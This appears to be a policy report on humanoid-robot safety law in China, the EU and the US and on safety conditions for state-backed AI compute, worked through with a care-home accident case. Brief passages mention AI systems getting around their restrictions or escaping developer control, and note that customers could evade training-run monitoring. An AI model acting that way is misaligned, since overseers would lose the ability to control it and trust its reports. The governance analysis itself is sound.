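| Document | Date | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it binds, and from when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard system for humanoids and embodied AI | 28 February 2026 | Published as a framework for future standards | Nobody |
| Guideline calling for at least 100 key standards by 2028 | August 2026 | Draft; comments closed on 23 September | Nobody |
| First six national standards | October 2026 | Published; voluntary | Companies that adopt them or sign contracts referring to them; in force from 1 April 2027 |
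| Ethics guidelines for robot research and development | 30 November 2026 | Issued | Addressed to developers; probably not binding on their own |
| Nine mandatory national standards, including one on ethics | 2 December 2026 | Proposed | Nobody yet; once in force, everyone who makes or sells humanoids in China, probably not before mid-2028 |

The February system has six parts, one of them on safety and ethics, according to Huanqiu's *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布* (2026). It sorts the standards that the industry needs and guides the committees that will write them. The August draft calls for at least 100 key standards by a set date. It also proposes common methods for grading robots' abilities, rules for unique identifiers, and assessments of social impact, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Neither document sets requirements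 for a particular robot, so a company can't violate either one.

The first six national standards do contain such requirements. Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025) announced in April 2025 that the authorities had approved drafting of the main series, and the six standards come into force about two years after that approval. E Lei, in charge of standards at the Beijing humanoid robot centre that led drafting of the part on movement, explains some of the figures in Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). A robot should update its information on its joints and posture at least 200 times a second and take no more than 20 milliseconds to compute a whole-body movement. It should succeed in at least 90 percent of attempts to pick up a rigid object with one arm, and 85 percent for objects that bend or break easily.

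These figures measure capability more than safety. A humanoid that just met the standard could fail with 15 out of 100 fragile objects, which would be acceptable in a laboratory but a problem in a care home. The clearest safety figure is a suggested maximum speed of 0.5 metres a second near people. At that speed, the 60-kilogram robot's forward motion carries only 7.5 joules, so a gentle collision would rarely injure anyone. But the robot can still fall over, which would involve nearly 70 times as much energy.

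One of the six standards covers simulated tests, which let different companies try their robots in the same virtual scenes. This makes results comparable and saves a lot of time, but a simulation may not reproduce a wet bathroom floor or a resident who grabs the robot's arm. All six standards are voluntary, according to RFID世界网's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026). A care home could still require them in its contract.

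#### The ethics guidelines

The science ministry's ethics guidelines of 30 November come closer to the care-home case. They cover robots that sense, decide and act on their own in changing surroundings, whatever their shape. According to IT之家's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则*, developers should reassess the risks after a major technical update, an increase in autonomy or a change of use. If necessary, they should repeat the ethics review and keep records. Companies that develop a robot together or buy parts of it from others should define who is responsible for what.

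Developers of robots intended for children, old people or people with disabilities should also carry out a special risk assessment and build in protection for these users. According to Global Times' English account, highly autonomous robots need a dedicated human oversight system, with set points at which a person must confirm the robot's decision. Developers of companion robots must not make longer use or stronger attachment a design goal, and must give users a way to end the relationship.

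The guidelines apply to research and development, and they are probably not binding on their own. When China's Ministry of Science and Technology (2024) published guidelines on brain-computer interfaces from the same subcommittee, it offered them to researchers "for reference". However, the *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), trial measures on ethics review, require a company to set up an ethics committee if its AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas. That committee could use the new guidelines to judge a project, but the company appoints its members, so the review lacks the independence of an outside laboratory's test.

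#### The proposed mandatory standards

工业和信息化部 (MIIT)'s *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) opened public comment from 3 to 9 December on whether to draft nine proposed mandatory standards. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) reports that the ethics standard has been allotted 18 months for drafting, with UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot among the participants. Drafting would therefore end in June 2028 at the earliest, and manufacturers usually get additional time to adapt. China's Standardisation Law prohibits the production, import and sale of products that fail a mandatory standard, so these standards would be much stronger than any China now has for humanoids.

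The ethics standard would require a robot to identify itself as a robot whenever it is switched on and to have a button that immediately turns off its emotional mode. It would limit "excessive" emotional companionship and bar robots from encouraging dependence. It would also require informed consent for data use, automatic data protection in private settings, encrypted storage of biometric data and permanent deletion of data when the owner scraps the robot. Xinhua also mentions a unique, tamper-proof code for each machine and rules for tracing responsibility.

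Care homes would be among the hardest places to apply these rules. The user would have to confirm intimate physical contact in advance, a sensible protection against unwanted touching. But a resident with dementia may be unable to confirm that she wants help with washing, and if she loses her balance, she could fall while the robot waits for an answer. The drafters will have to decide whether lifting and steadying count as intimate contact and whether a nurse or relative can consent for the resident.

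Two of the other eight standards, on mechanical and electrical safety, may do more to prevent injuries. Another covers what ABC Color calls "sistemas de registro", which could mean event logs or a register of robots. An event log would be more useful after a robot falls, because it could show which software version was running and what the cameras recorded.

#### The care home in China

If the accident happened in China today, the maker would have tested the update by its own methods. The ethics guidelines would advise a new risk assessment for a major update, but the company decides which updates are major. China has rules on remote updates for cars, which Perlo and colleagues attribute to officials' concern that such updates can contain bugs or conceal defects. It has no comparable binding rule for humanoids.

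China's rules on recalls of consumer goods, in force since 2020, require producers and sellers to report within two working days any product that has caused a serious injury. The market regulator can order a recall. These duties may not apply to a robot that a company leases to a care home, because it is unclear whether such a robot is a consumer product. Under the Civil Code, a resident injured by the robot can claim compensation from the producer or the seller if a defect caused the injury, and from the care home if it was negligent. The resident would have to prove the defect, which is difficult without the maker's data.

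The identity platform for humanoid robots that opened in Beijing in June would make them easier to find. Stopping them also requires a record of which software version each robot runs, and an official with the power to order the maker to withdraw that version.

### Machine law and liability in the European Union

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the previous directive on 20 January 2027 and applies directly in all member states. It covers humanoids along with every other kind of machine. Before selling a machine, manufacturers must assess its risks, design it to reduce them, and document how they did so. Perlo and colleagues quote a requirement that a machine must not "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". This is easier to check for a robot arm behind a fence than for a humanoid meant to help wherever someone needs it.

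An outside body has to examine only certain kinds of machine, including those with "self-evolving" behaviour that use machine learning to perform a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping. If a learned model controls a humanoid's movements but a conventional safety system can override it, the manufacturer may be able to certify the robot without an outside examination. It is also uncertain whether a model counts as self-evolving if it learns only before sale and then changes only through updates.

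The rules are also weak on updates. Whoever makes a "substantial modification" to a robot is responsible for a new safety assessment, but the Regulation limits that term to changes the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. A care home that installs its own software may therefore need a new assessment, while an update the manufacturer planned may not. The manufacturer must still ensure that its robots meet the safety requirements. The Regulation also requires a log of safety software versions to be kept for five years after each upload, which would help investigators in the care-home case.

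The AI Act of 2024 would add duties for high-risk AI, including risk management, human oversight, testing for accuracy and reporting serious incidents. The EU has delayed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, as The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The AI Act originally put machinery in the second group. A care robot sold in 2027 would therefore have to meet the machine rules more than a year before any of the AI Act's high-risk duties could apply.

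The EU has made more progress on compensation. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defect in an update under its control, even if the robot was safe when it left the factory. The injured person doesn't have to prove negligence. If the technical evidence makes the defect too hard to prove, a court can order the company to disclose its records and may presume the robot was defective.

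In the care-home case, the maker would have tested the original robot, possibly along with an outside body, but would probably have tested the update alone. The maker must inform the authorities if it finds that the robot presents a risk, and national authorities can order a recall. The Machinery Regulation doesn't require the care home to report a risk, though national health or workplace law may. The resident has a good chance of compensation, but her claim doesn't stop the other robots from being used. The first warning that the update is dangerous may therefore depend on a nurse complaining to the maker.

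The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies now, so a care home that records residents needs a legal basis and must explain what it does with the recordings. Perlo and colleagues find it unclear how people can opt out when a robot moves through shared spaces. For example, a visitor who chooses not to speak to a robot can still hardly avoid being seen by it in a corridor.

### The American patchwork

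The United States has no federal safety law specifically for humanoids, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no specific standard for robots. OSHA can enforce employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. Employers must also report a worker's death within eight hours and a worker's admission to hospital within 24 hours. These strict duties protect workers such as nurses, but not the residents they care for.

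The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is responsible for products that people use at home or in similar places. Makers, importers and sellers must report to it within 24 hours of learning of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. They usually recall products voluntarily, but the CPSC can order a recall after a hearing. Its authority would normally cover a humanoid sold for private homes. It might also cover a professional robot in a care home, since residents live there, but the robot's maker could dispute this.

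The rules that apply to a humanoid robot could depend more on the maker's stated purpose for it than on its shape. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates patient lifts as medical devices. A humanoid sold for lifting patients will probably come under FDA rules, and a nursing home using it would then have to report a serious injury to the manufacturer within ten working days. A robot sold only to carry drinks would probably not be a medical device, even if it fell on a resident.

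State courts would decide who pays. The resident could sue the maker for a defect and the care home for negligence, and each could blame the other or the software supplier. A successful claim can be very expensive for the defendant, which gives American makers a strong reason to be careful. But it often comes years after the accident, when the robot and its software are out of date.

US oversight of automated vehicles is a better model. Since 2021 the country's road safety agency has required companies to report certain crashes involving these vehicles. A proposed programme described by Perlo and colleagues would require participating makers to share how they trained their vehicles, where the vehicles are supposed to drive and how people supervise them. No agency collects this information for humanoids, and Perlo and colleagues say it's unclear which one should.

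### A standard for robots that have to balance

All these systems rely on international standards. ISO standards are voluntary, but a contract or law can refer to them, and courts often use them to judge whether a company took reasonable care. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and the cells they work in. ISO 13482 covers service robots, including those that help people in their daily lives, so it is the closest fit for the care home.

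Robots that share a workspace with people have to limit the force of a collision. The ISO technical specification that introduced these limits allows 140 newtons of steady pressure on the chest and twice that for a brief blow. If the falling humanoid's 500 joules were absorbed over ten centimetres, the average force would be

500 ÷ 0.1 = 5,000 newtons.

Even a tenth of that would exceed both limits. Padding and a lighter body help, but a full-sized humanoid that falls on someone cannot be expected to stay within limits designed for arms. Its makers have to prevent the fall, control its direction or keep people at a distance.

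Since 2025, ISO has been working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that actively balance on legs or wheels. The standard has to define a safe stop for a machine that can't simply switch off. It would greatly improve safety in factories and warehouses, where an employer can train the workers and mark out a zone around the robot. It would not directly cover care homes, where the people most likely to get hurt can't move away quickly.

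### What Perlo and colleagues find missing

Of the risks that Perlo and colleagues examined, existing rules cover physical safety and privacy best, but these rules still have gaps. The first is certification, which is easier for cars because they mostly stay on roads. For other robots, it often isn't clear which regulator is responsible. The second is a lack of reliable tests for robots' abilities and behaviour, including whether they work as well in reality as in simulation and whether they stay within their intended area of use.

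The third gap is monitoring after the sale. The Machinery Regulation requires that people can correct a machine "at all times", but Perlo and colleagues ask whether that means intervening in a movement, sending an update or something else, and who is supposed to do it. They recommend that robots carry a "black box" that stores sensor data, and if possible the model's reasoning, from the minutes before an accident. They acknowledge that this creates a new privacy risk. In a care home, a recorder used to investigate falls would also film residents undressing, so access would have to be very limited.

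Perlo and colleagues also found hardly any rules on job losses, concentration of economic power or people's emotional attachment to robots. China's proposed ethics standard is not yet in force, but it deals with attachment in some detail, which puts Chinese regulators ahead of Western ones on this point. The standard doesn't address job losses, and the responsibility clauses reported in the press don't settle who would pay the injured resident.

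For liability, they point to the British model, in which a named company answers for a self-driving car, and to a German rule that holds the car's keeper strictly liable at a high level of automation. In the care home example, the German rule would let the resident claim from the home immediately. But the home can't inspect the maker's software and would be paying for the maker's mistake. The rule could work if the home had compulsory insurance and the insurer could recover the money from the maker.

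### Would early rules fix immature designs?

Humanoids are changing quickly, and a detailed rule could force makers to keep a poor design. A mandatory switch that immediately cuts the power would suit robot arms but not walking robots. Requiring every humanoid to compute its movements in a certain way could exclude a safer method not yet invented. China's first national standards took effect two years after approval, long enough for several generations of robot models.

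E Lei argues that the Chinese standards set minimum requirements and leave the technical route open. He says common interfaces and tests are useful precisely because the industry is young, since suppliers don't have to adapt their parts to each robot. This is convincing for interfaces, but for performance requirements it depends on the figure. A minimum grip success rate allows any design, while a fixed computing time for movements assumes something about how the controller works.

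Small companies have a stronger case against expensive testing. One of the smaller Chinese makers ships about 30 humanoids in half a year. If it ran all of them for ten hours a day, it would need about 100 days to complete the 30,000-hour test. If every update required this test, the company might release fewer updates, including fixes for dangerous faults. A regulator could require the full test only for large fleets and robots that work near vulnerable people, and a staged release for the rest.

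Perlo and colleagues concede that the market may give companies some incentive to make humanoids safe, because safety can be a selling point, as privacy has been for Apple. They also expect companies to face pressure to sell quickly. A care home that wants the safest humanoid currently has no accident figures to compare, so makers can't earn much of a reputation for safety.

The objection is much weaker against rules that don't prescribe a design. A duty to report injuries, record software versions and be able to return a fleet to the previous version would apply equally to robots with two legs, four legs or wheels. It would also give the people writing later standards real accidents to work from. It would cost a maker of 30 robots very little, and in the care-home case it could stop the faulty update before a second robot fell.

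## What oversight comes with state-backed compute?

A government that leases land to a data centre or pays for its computing time can write safety duties into the contract. This practice, called conditionality, makes public money, land, power or computing time depend on safety, security or reporting duties. The company accepts the duties when it signs, so the government may not need a new law. Governments already attach many conditions to the compute they support, but most concern ownership, chips, energy and the security of the building, and few concern the models trained there.

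### What a public landlord could ask for

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Large clusters are hard to hide, regulators can count chips and operations, and an owner can refuse access. State support strengthens all these advantages. A government that owns the land knows where the site is and who occupies it, the electricity company meters the site's power use, and the government can take back the land or stop buying computing time.

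The most basic condition is security. A thief who copies a model's weights (its parameters) gets the model without paying to train it. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes, which fit on one portable drive. An operator can control who enters the building and limit how fast data leaves the part that stores the weights. At 10 megabits a second, copying two terabytes would take more than 18 days, which gives the operator time to notice.

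A government could also require developers to disclose large training runs before they start, including the planned amount of compute. It could ask for independent specialists to test whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Incident reports would cover events such as the theft of model weights or an AI system getting around its restrictions. Finally, the contract could include a power to suspend a training run, a customer or the whole site. Suspending one run costs much less than closing the site because the operator can use the chips for other work in the meantime.

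### An American order that lasted six months

The clearest example of a government attaching conditions to its support for compute is an order President Joe Biden signed on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), told the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each where companies could build frontier data centres. Applicants would have had to describe their security measures and the training they planned to do there.

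The leases were to require technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, which expressly covered model weights. Data centre owners or operators would also have had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing AI, on evaluating models "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site". This went further than most AI laws because it had no compute threshold and included models that a company had trained elsewhere and only ran on federal land. Tenants would have had to disclose their investors and take part in regular assessments of how their models might affect national security.

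The order was weaker on what would happen after a bad test result. The evaluation clause called for collaboration but gave the institute no veto over a model's training or release. The departments had to include these duties only to the extent that they considered them consistent with their legal powers and the public interest.

President Trump repealed the order on 23 July 2025. His replacement order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), still allows for the use of federal land but does not require anyone to disclose or evaluate models. It also provides for financial support, such as loans, grants and tax incentives, for large projects. For environmental review, it presumes that federal aid below half of a project's cost does not give the government substantial control. This presumption does not directly affect AI safety, but it fits the administration's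 general view that the state should help companies build and otherwise leave them alone.

Apparently no company signed a lease on Biden's terms, so it is unknown whether developers would have accepted them. The AI Safety Institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and tests models by voluntary agreement.

### The terms at public sites today

#### Federal land in the United States

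The U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) sets out the terms for leasing land at Oak Ridge. The strictest terms concern foreign influence. A bidder must be an American company with majority American ownership and control, and must tell the department within 15 business days if a change in ownership makes its earlier disclosures inaccurate. It must also certify that nobody involved in the project appears on certain government lists, including the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which now includes Unitree.

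Bidders must submit a security plan covering cyber, physical, supply-chain and other risks. The department can review security throughout the lease, demand further measures and end the lease if a serious risk remains. Its staff may enter the property at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency.

Bidders submit a project plan with 17 parts. One covers who will use the data centre and how, but none covers testing the models. The Department of Energy could still add tests, because it intends to refine the security plan with the winning bidder. All four federal sites require separate lease negotiations, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains in *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*.

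Security carries limited weight when the department compares bids. The security plan is part of the project plan, which is one of the two least important of the five selection factors. The most important are what the government gets in return for the land and whether the bidder can finance the project. The department can still reject a bidder that poses a serious security risk.

Tenants pay for their own projects, but some may seek a federal loan for up to 80 percent of the eligible costs of their power supply. The government could also set conditions in the loan contract, perhaps more effectively, because the borrower needs the money before it can build.

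#### The European gigafactories

The EU has not yet chosen the companies that will run its AI gigafactories, so no operating contract is in force. Its announcements mostly cover the number of processors, the financing and who gets access. The public buyers could attach safety duties to the computing time they pass on to users. The EU would have to include those duties in its agreement with the operator to cover the operator's private customers as well.

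Some duties will apply in any case. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires most data centre and cloud operators to manage security risks, warn the authorities within 24 hours of a significant incident, and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. These rules would cover a break-in or a major service failure, but not a model that was found in testing to be good at designing weapons, because nothing would have gone wrong with the building or the network.

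#### Public clusters in China

China's best-known conditions concern chips and electricity. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel orders for them. China also limits how much energy new data centres may use for cooling and other overheads. At the national computing hubs, a new large centre may draw no more than 1.2 kilowatts in total for each kilowatt its computing equipment uses.

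No known public rule makes time on a state-backed Chinese cluster depend on tests of the models trained there. Such a rule would be possible, since the chip rule imposes a far more expensive condition and a safety test needs only a small team and a tiny part of the cluster.

### Duties that apply whoever owns the chips

Most binding duties on frontier developers come from general law. The main rules work as follows:

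| Duty | EU AI Act, from 10²⁵ FLOP | California, from 10²⁶ FLOP | China, services for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Protect the model and its hardware | Large developers publish how they protect unreleased weights | General network security law |
| Disclosure | Notify the Commission within two weeks | Publish a report at release | Register before launch |
| Testing | Developer must evaluate the model, including by simulated attacks | Large developers publish their risk assessments | Provider tests the service; the regulator can check |
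| Incidents | Report serious incidents without undue delay | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report network security incidents |
| Power to stop | Commission can take a model off the market | None; fines of up to $1 million per violation | Regulator can suspend the service |

The EU's AI Act applies to any general-purpose model on the EU market, even if it was trained outside the EU. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause serious harm on a large scale. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, so it should usually report a large run while still planning it. The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 and can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. It can also restrict a model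 on the market or withdraw it, but the Act does not clearly let it halt a training run in progress.

California's law has been in force since January 2026, and its duties on "large" developers apply to those with annual revenue of more than $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models; Law Takes Effect January 1, 2027" (April 2026). It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. California's law also requires a group of experts to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for safe and equitable AI. If the state ever pays for the cluster, it could set the terms of use as well as regulate frontier developers by law.

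The US government prefers voluntary arrangements. Most of Trump's executive order of June 2026 deals with protecting government computer systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). GovCIO Media's *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers* reports that the order also provides for a classified procedure to decide which AI systems count as "covered frontier models", and a voluntary framework for testing such models' cyber abilities before release. The proposed review period shrank from 90 to 30 days, GovCIO Media adds. The government is not allowed to use the framework to require a licence, a permit or advance approval. A clause in a land lease is arguably none of these, so the Energy Department might still be able to ask its tenants to take part.

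In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for AI risks ("Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development", Associated Press, 2026). An outside auditor could improve on what most laws require, but the accord is not legally enforceable. If a company dismissed its auditor after a critical report, the government could complain publicly but could not penalize the company for breaking the accord.

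The federal government has also used funding conditions against AI regulation. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to deny part of their broadband funding to states with AI laws that the department considers onerous. The government could presumably make a federal lease depend on a safety test in the same way.

#### Chinese registration and the words of the Plan

In China, a company that offers generative AI to the public must carry out a security assessment and register with the internet regulator if the service could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical document lists 31 kinds of risk to test for, including discrimination, privacy violations and content that undermines state power, so the assessment serves political control as well as safety. The rules don't apply to research that a company keeps to itself. A developer can therefore train a very capable model on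 a public cluster and use it internally without registering it.

In EUCLERA's translation, the Five-Year Plan calls for stronger algorithm registration and security assessment, and a "full-lifecycle AI risk management system". The government will also strengthen a framework for "security monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response". The newsletter AI Safety in China points out that this wording closely follows Xi Jinping's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025. The new language is a real change from the previous plan, which mentioned AI safety only briefly.

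According to AI Safety in China, however, the only concrete dangers the Plan names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. These are mostly harms that people cause with existing AI systems. The examples don't include a model that helps someone build a weapon or escapes its developer's control. Qi Xiangdong, a security entrepreneur and delegate to the annual political meetings in Beijing, did warn about loss of control. Another participant, the former industry minister Miao Wei, proposed an emergency system across several ministries with regular drills. Drafters may have kept the wording general so that it would last five years, and ministries can add specific risks later.

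In a different chapter, the Plan also calls for nationwide monitoring of computing power, to match users with available chips. In principle, the same monitoring could alert a safety authority when one customer reserves tens of thousands of chips for months. The chapters on computing and AI governance don't connect the two systems, so this would require deciding who receives the data and what they may do with it.

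### What a compute threshold catches

The example cluster from the discussion of frontier training performs about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second. It therefore reaches the EU threshold in

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days.

Smaller public machines can also reach it. The following times assume 40 percent utilisation and a single user with the whole machine:

| Machine | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
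|---|---|---|
| Example cluster of 100,000 chips | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| Lux at Oak Ridge | 14 days | 145 days |
| Zhengzhou cluster, 60,000 Chinese chips | 16 days | 161 days |
| Average Chinese AI computing centre | 59 days | 590 days |

A developer could reach the EU threshold with sole use of a public cluster for a few weeks. Even the minimum purchase of time on Lux could bring a developer under the EU's strictest rules. Developers can't reach the California threshold on most shared machines, because they would need the whole system for five months and no operator is likely to give one customer that much time.

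Robot control models are far below both thresholds. Kim, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) disclosed the training of one in *OpenVLA*. It has 7 billion parameters and took 21,500 hours on Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a peak rate of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At an assumed utilisation of 40 percent, that is

21,500 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 10²² FLOP,

a thousandth of the EU threshold. The example cluster could do it in about four minutes.

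This figure covers only the training on robot data, but both laws also count earlier training towards the threshold. The EU Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation, and California's law includes the training of the model that a developer builds on. OpenVLA builds on Llama 2, a Meta language model with 7 billion parameters that was trained on 2 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that training needed about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. Including it brings OpenVLA's total to about 9.4 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. The parts that process images would add somewhat more.

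Counting the base model's training compute does not automatically make the robot company responsible for that model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. OpenVLA's robot training used about 12 percent as much compute as Llama 2's training. For a robot based on a frontier model, the share would be even smaller. The frontier developer would keep its duties, but it might know little about the robot.

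The thresholds therefore apply to models because of their possible general abilities, while product safety law deals with the harm a robot can do. Lowering the thresholds a thousandfold to include such robots would make little sense, because they would also apply to thousands of harmless language and image models.

Thresholds also miss some capable general models. Training DeepSeek's V3 took only about a third of the compute set by the EU threshold, and the example cluster could do it in 23 hours. Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, partly because developers can improve a model after its main training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends thresholds as a first filter for finding the models that regulators should examine more closely.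 The EU's approach is similar, because the Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its abilities are comparable to those of models above it. A lease could avoid the problem by requiring a basic test of every large model trained on the site.

### Should public compute come with safety duties?

The best argument for attaching conditions to state support is that they can fill gaps in general law. The United States has no binding federal rules for frontier models, and China's registration rules exclude models that a company uses only internally. A contract can cover both gaps, and it can apply during training, before a product is released. Taxpayers also have reason to ask for conditions because they share the risk. If someone steals a model from a site built on public land with a federal loan, the public has helped pay to develop the stolen model.

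Developers could avoid the duties by building elsewhere, which is a serious objection where public support is small compared with private investment, as in the United States. How many would leave depends on how much they value the site. At an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour, a cluster of 100,000 chips that opens 180 days earlier earns about $864 million more. A developer is unlikely to give that up to avoid an outside test, especially since most of the chips could keep working during it. But if federal land doesn't save time, even mild conditions may drive companies away, and progress at the federal sites has been slow so far.

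A company that moves abroad may still have to meet American conditions. When the Commerce Department approved G42's chip purchases for Abu Dhabi, it attached strict security and reporting requirements. The department has much less influence over a foreign site that uses Chinese chips.

A second objection is that metering doesn't reveal what the chips are doing. If the example cluster draws 150 megawatts for 90 days, the meter will show

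150 MW × 24 × 90 = 324,000 megawatt-hours.

That could mean one frontier run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 31 separate runs at the EU threshold, or no training at all if the chips served customers. The operator has records of which customer used how many chips and for how long, but a customer can lie about the work's purpose or split one run among several accounts.

Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposes a stricter method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and the developer would keep a record of the training. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the training and check whether the results matched the snapshots. This would make it much harder to hide a large training run, but it requires changes to the chips' software and a way to protect trade secrets. No government is known to require it at a public site. For now, a duty to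 disclose training runs works best when the developer risks losing its lease for a false statement.

That penalty may be too harsh to use. When an Oak Ridge lease ends, the tenant must remove its buildings at its own expense, unless the government keeps them without paying. No department will impose this on a company for filing an incident report two days late, and the company knows it. Smaller penalties, such as a fine or a month without access to part of the cluster, would be more believable. Conditions are also easiest to agree on before construction starts, while the company still wants the land and the government has not yet staked its reputation on the project.

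The most troubling objection is that the state may misuse its access. Biden's order would also have required tenants to offer their models to the government for national security purposes on fair commercial terms, so even a lease with serious safety duties would have served the state's interests. At Oak Ridge, the Energy Department can exclude a bidder or end a lease after a review of foreign influence, and the company can't appeal. An official could use this power against a company whose owner had criticised the president. In China, where the security assessment already covers political content, closer access to training could make censorship more thorough.

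A carefully drafted contract can reduce this danger. Evaluators can test a model through a restricted connection without receiving its weights, and the contract can limit the tests to listed dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The contract can also let a company challenge a suspension before an independent court or arbitrator. These protections would work better in the United States and the EU than in China, where courts are not independent of the Communist Party.

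## Can the same ministries promote these technologies and police them?

An official who has the power to stop a robot fleet may be less willing to do so if their superiors judge them by how many robots are at work. China's industry ministry, MIIT, has this conflict because it runs the campaign to deploy humanoids and also organises the drafting of their safety standards. The US Commerce Department and the European Commission have milder versions of the same conflict.

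### MIIT and the robot makers

In December 2025 MIIT set up a committee to write industry standards for humanoids and embodied AI. MIIT's chief engineer, Xie Shaofeng, chairs it, and the vice-chairmen include Wang Xingxing of Unitree and Peng Zhihui of AgiBot, according to SESEC's *MIIT Establishes New Technical Committee for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*. More than half of the 76 members come from companies, all of them Chinese-owned. SESEC's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026) includes people from UBTech, Huawei, Xiaomi and 14 universities, but nobody from a hospital, care home, trade union, consumer group or insurer. The Ministry of Emergency Management, which is responsible for workplace safety, has one member, from its institute for natural hazards.

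The committee has a working group on safety, but officials mostly describe the committee's work in commercial terms. MIIT's deputy head, Ke Jixing, said the committee would make the industry more competitive internationally, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT sets up standardization committee for humanoid robots* (2025). Ma (2026), in *Nation sets standards to propel humanoid robot industry toward mass production*, reports that officials at the committee's July meeting gave standards a guiding role in large-scale commercialisation. Many standards, such as one for a common plug, make robots easier to sell without making them less safe, but safety and commercial aims conflict when a stricter test would delay a sale.

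The mandatory standards that MIIT proposed in December 2026 will matter more than the committee's voluntary ones. N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026) lists UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot among the main drafters of the ethics standard, together with Peking University and a state standards institute. The notice from MIIT (工业和信息化部) leaves the details to an attached plan and directs objections to the ministry's science and technology department. According to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026), the standard would define the responsibilities of both regulators and manufacturers. If the reports are right, three robot makers will help define the duties of the regulators who supervise them.

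MIIT shares oversight of robots with other authorities. China's national standards authority must approve each project for a mandatory standard, and the market regulator can order recalls. In its November ethics guidelines, the science ministry asks developers to make sure that people can suspend or end a robot's operation, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). Another authority could therefore act against a dangerous robot, but it would probably judge it by a standard that MIIT and the manufacturers had drafted.

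### Commerce and the Commission

The US Commerce Department promotes exports of American AI and decides which AI chips companies may sell to China. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation its current name in June 2025, he asked it to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The center, a small office that needs developers' consent to test their models, therefore also represents those developers' interests abroad.

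In the United States, promotion and policing are more separate for robots. Commerce handles the trade investigations, while OSHA and the CPSC, the agencies for workplace and consumer safety, are outside the department. A lack of specific rules weakens American oversight of humanoids more than a conflict of interest does.

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and supports AI and robotics research. The Commission is also raising money for the gigafactories. If it took a model off the market, it might deprive a computing centre it had helped to finance of its main customer. But the Commission faces more outside checks than MIIT. Its bills need the consent of the European Parliament and the member states, companies can challenge its decisions in court, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. National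 authorities, not the Commission, inspect the robots on sale.

### The case for keeping the roles together

Most of the people who know how humanoids fail work for the companies that build them. A committee without them could easily demand a test that no laboratory can perform, or overlook a fault that is well known in the industry. Xinhua reports that more than 120 institutes, companies and users helped write China's 2026 standard system. Companies normally help write standards elsewhere too; for example, manufacturers' engineers sit on ISO committees.

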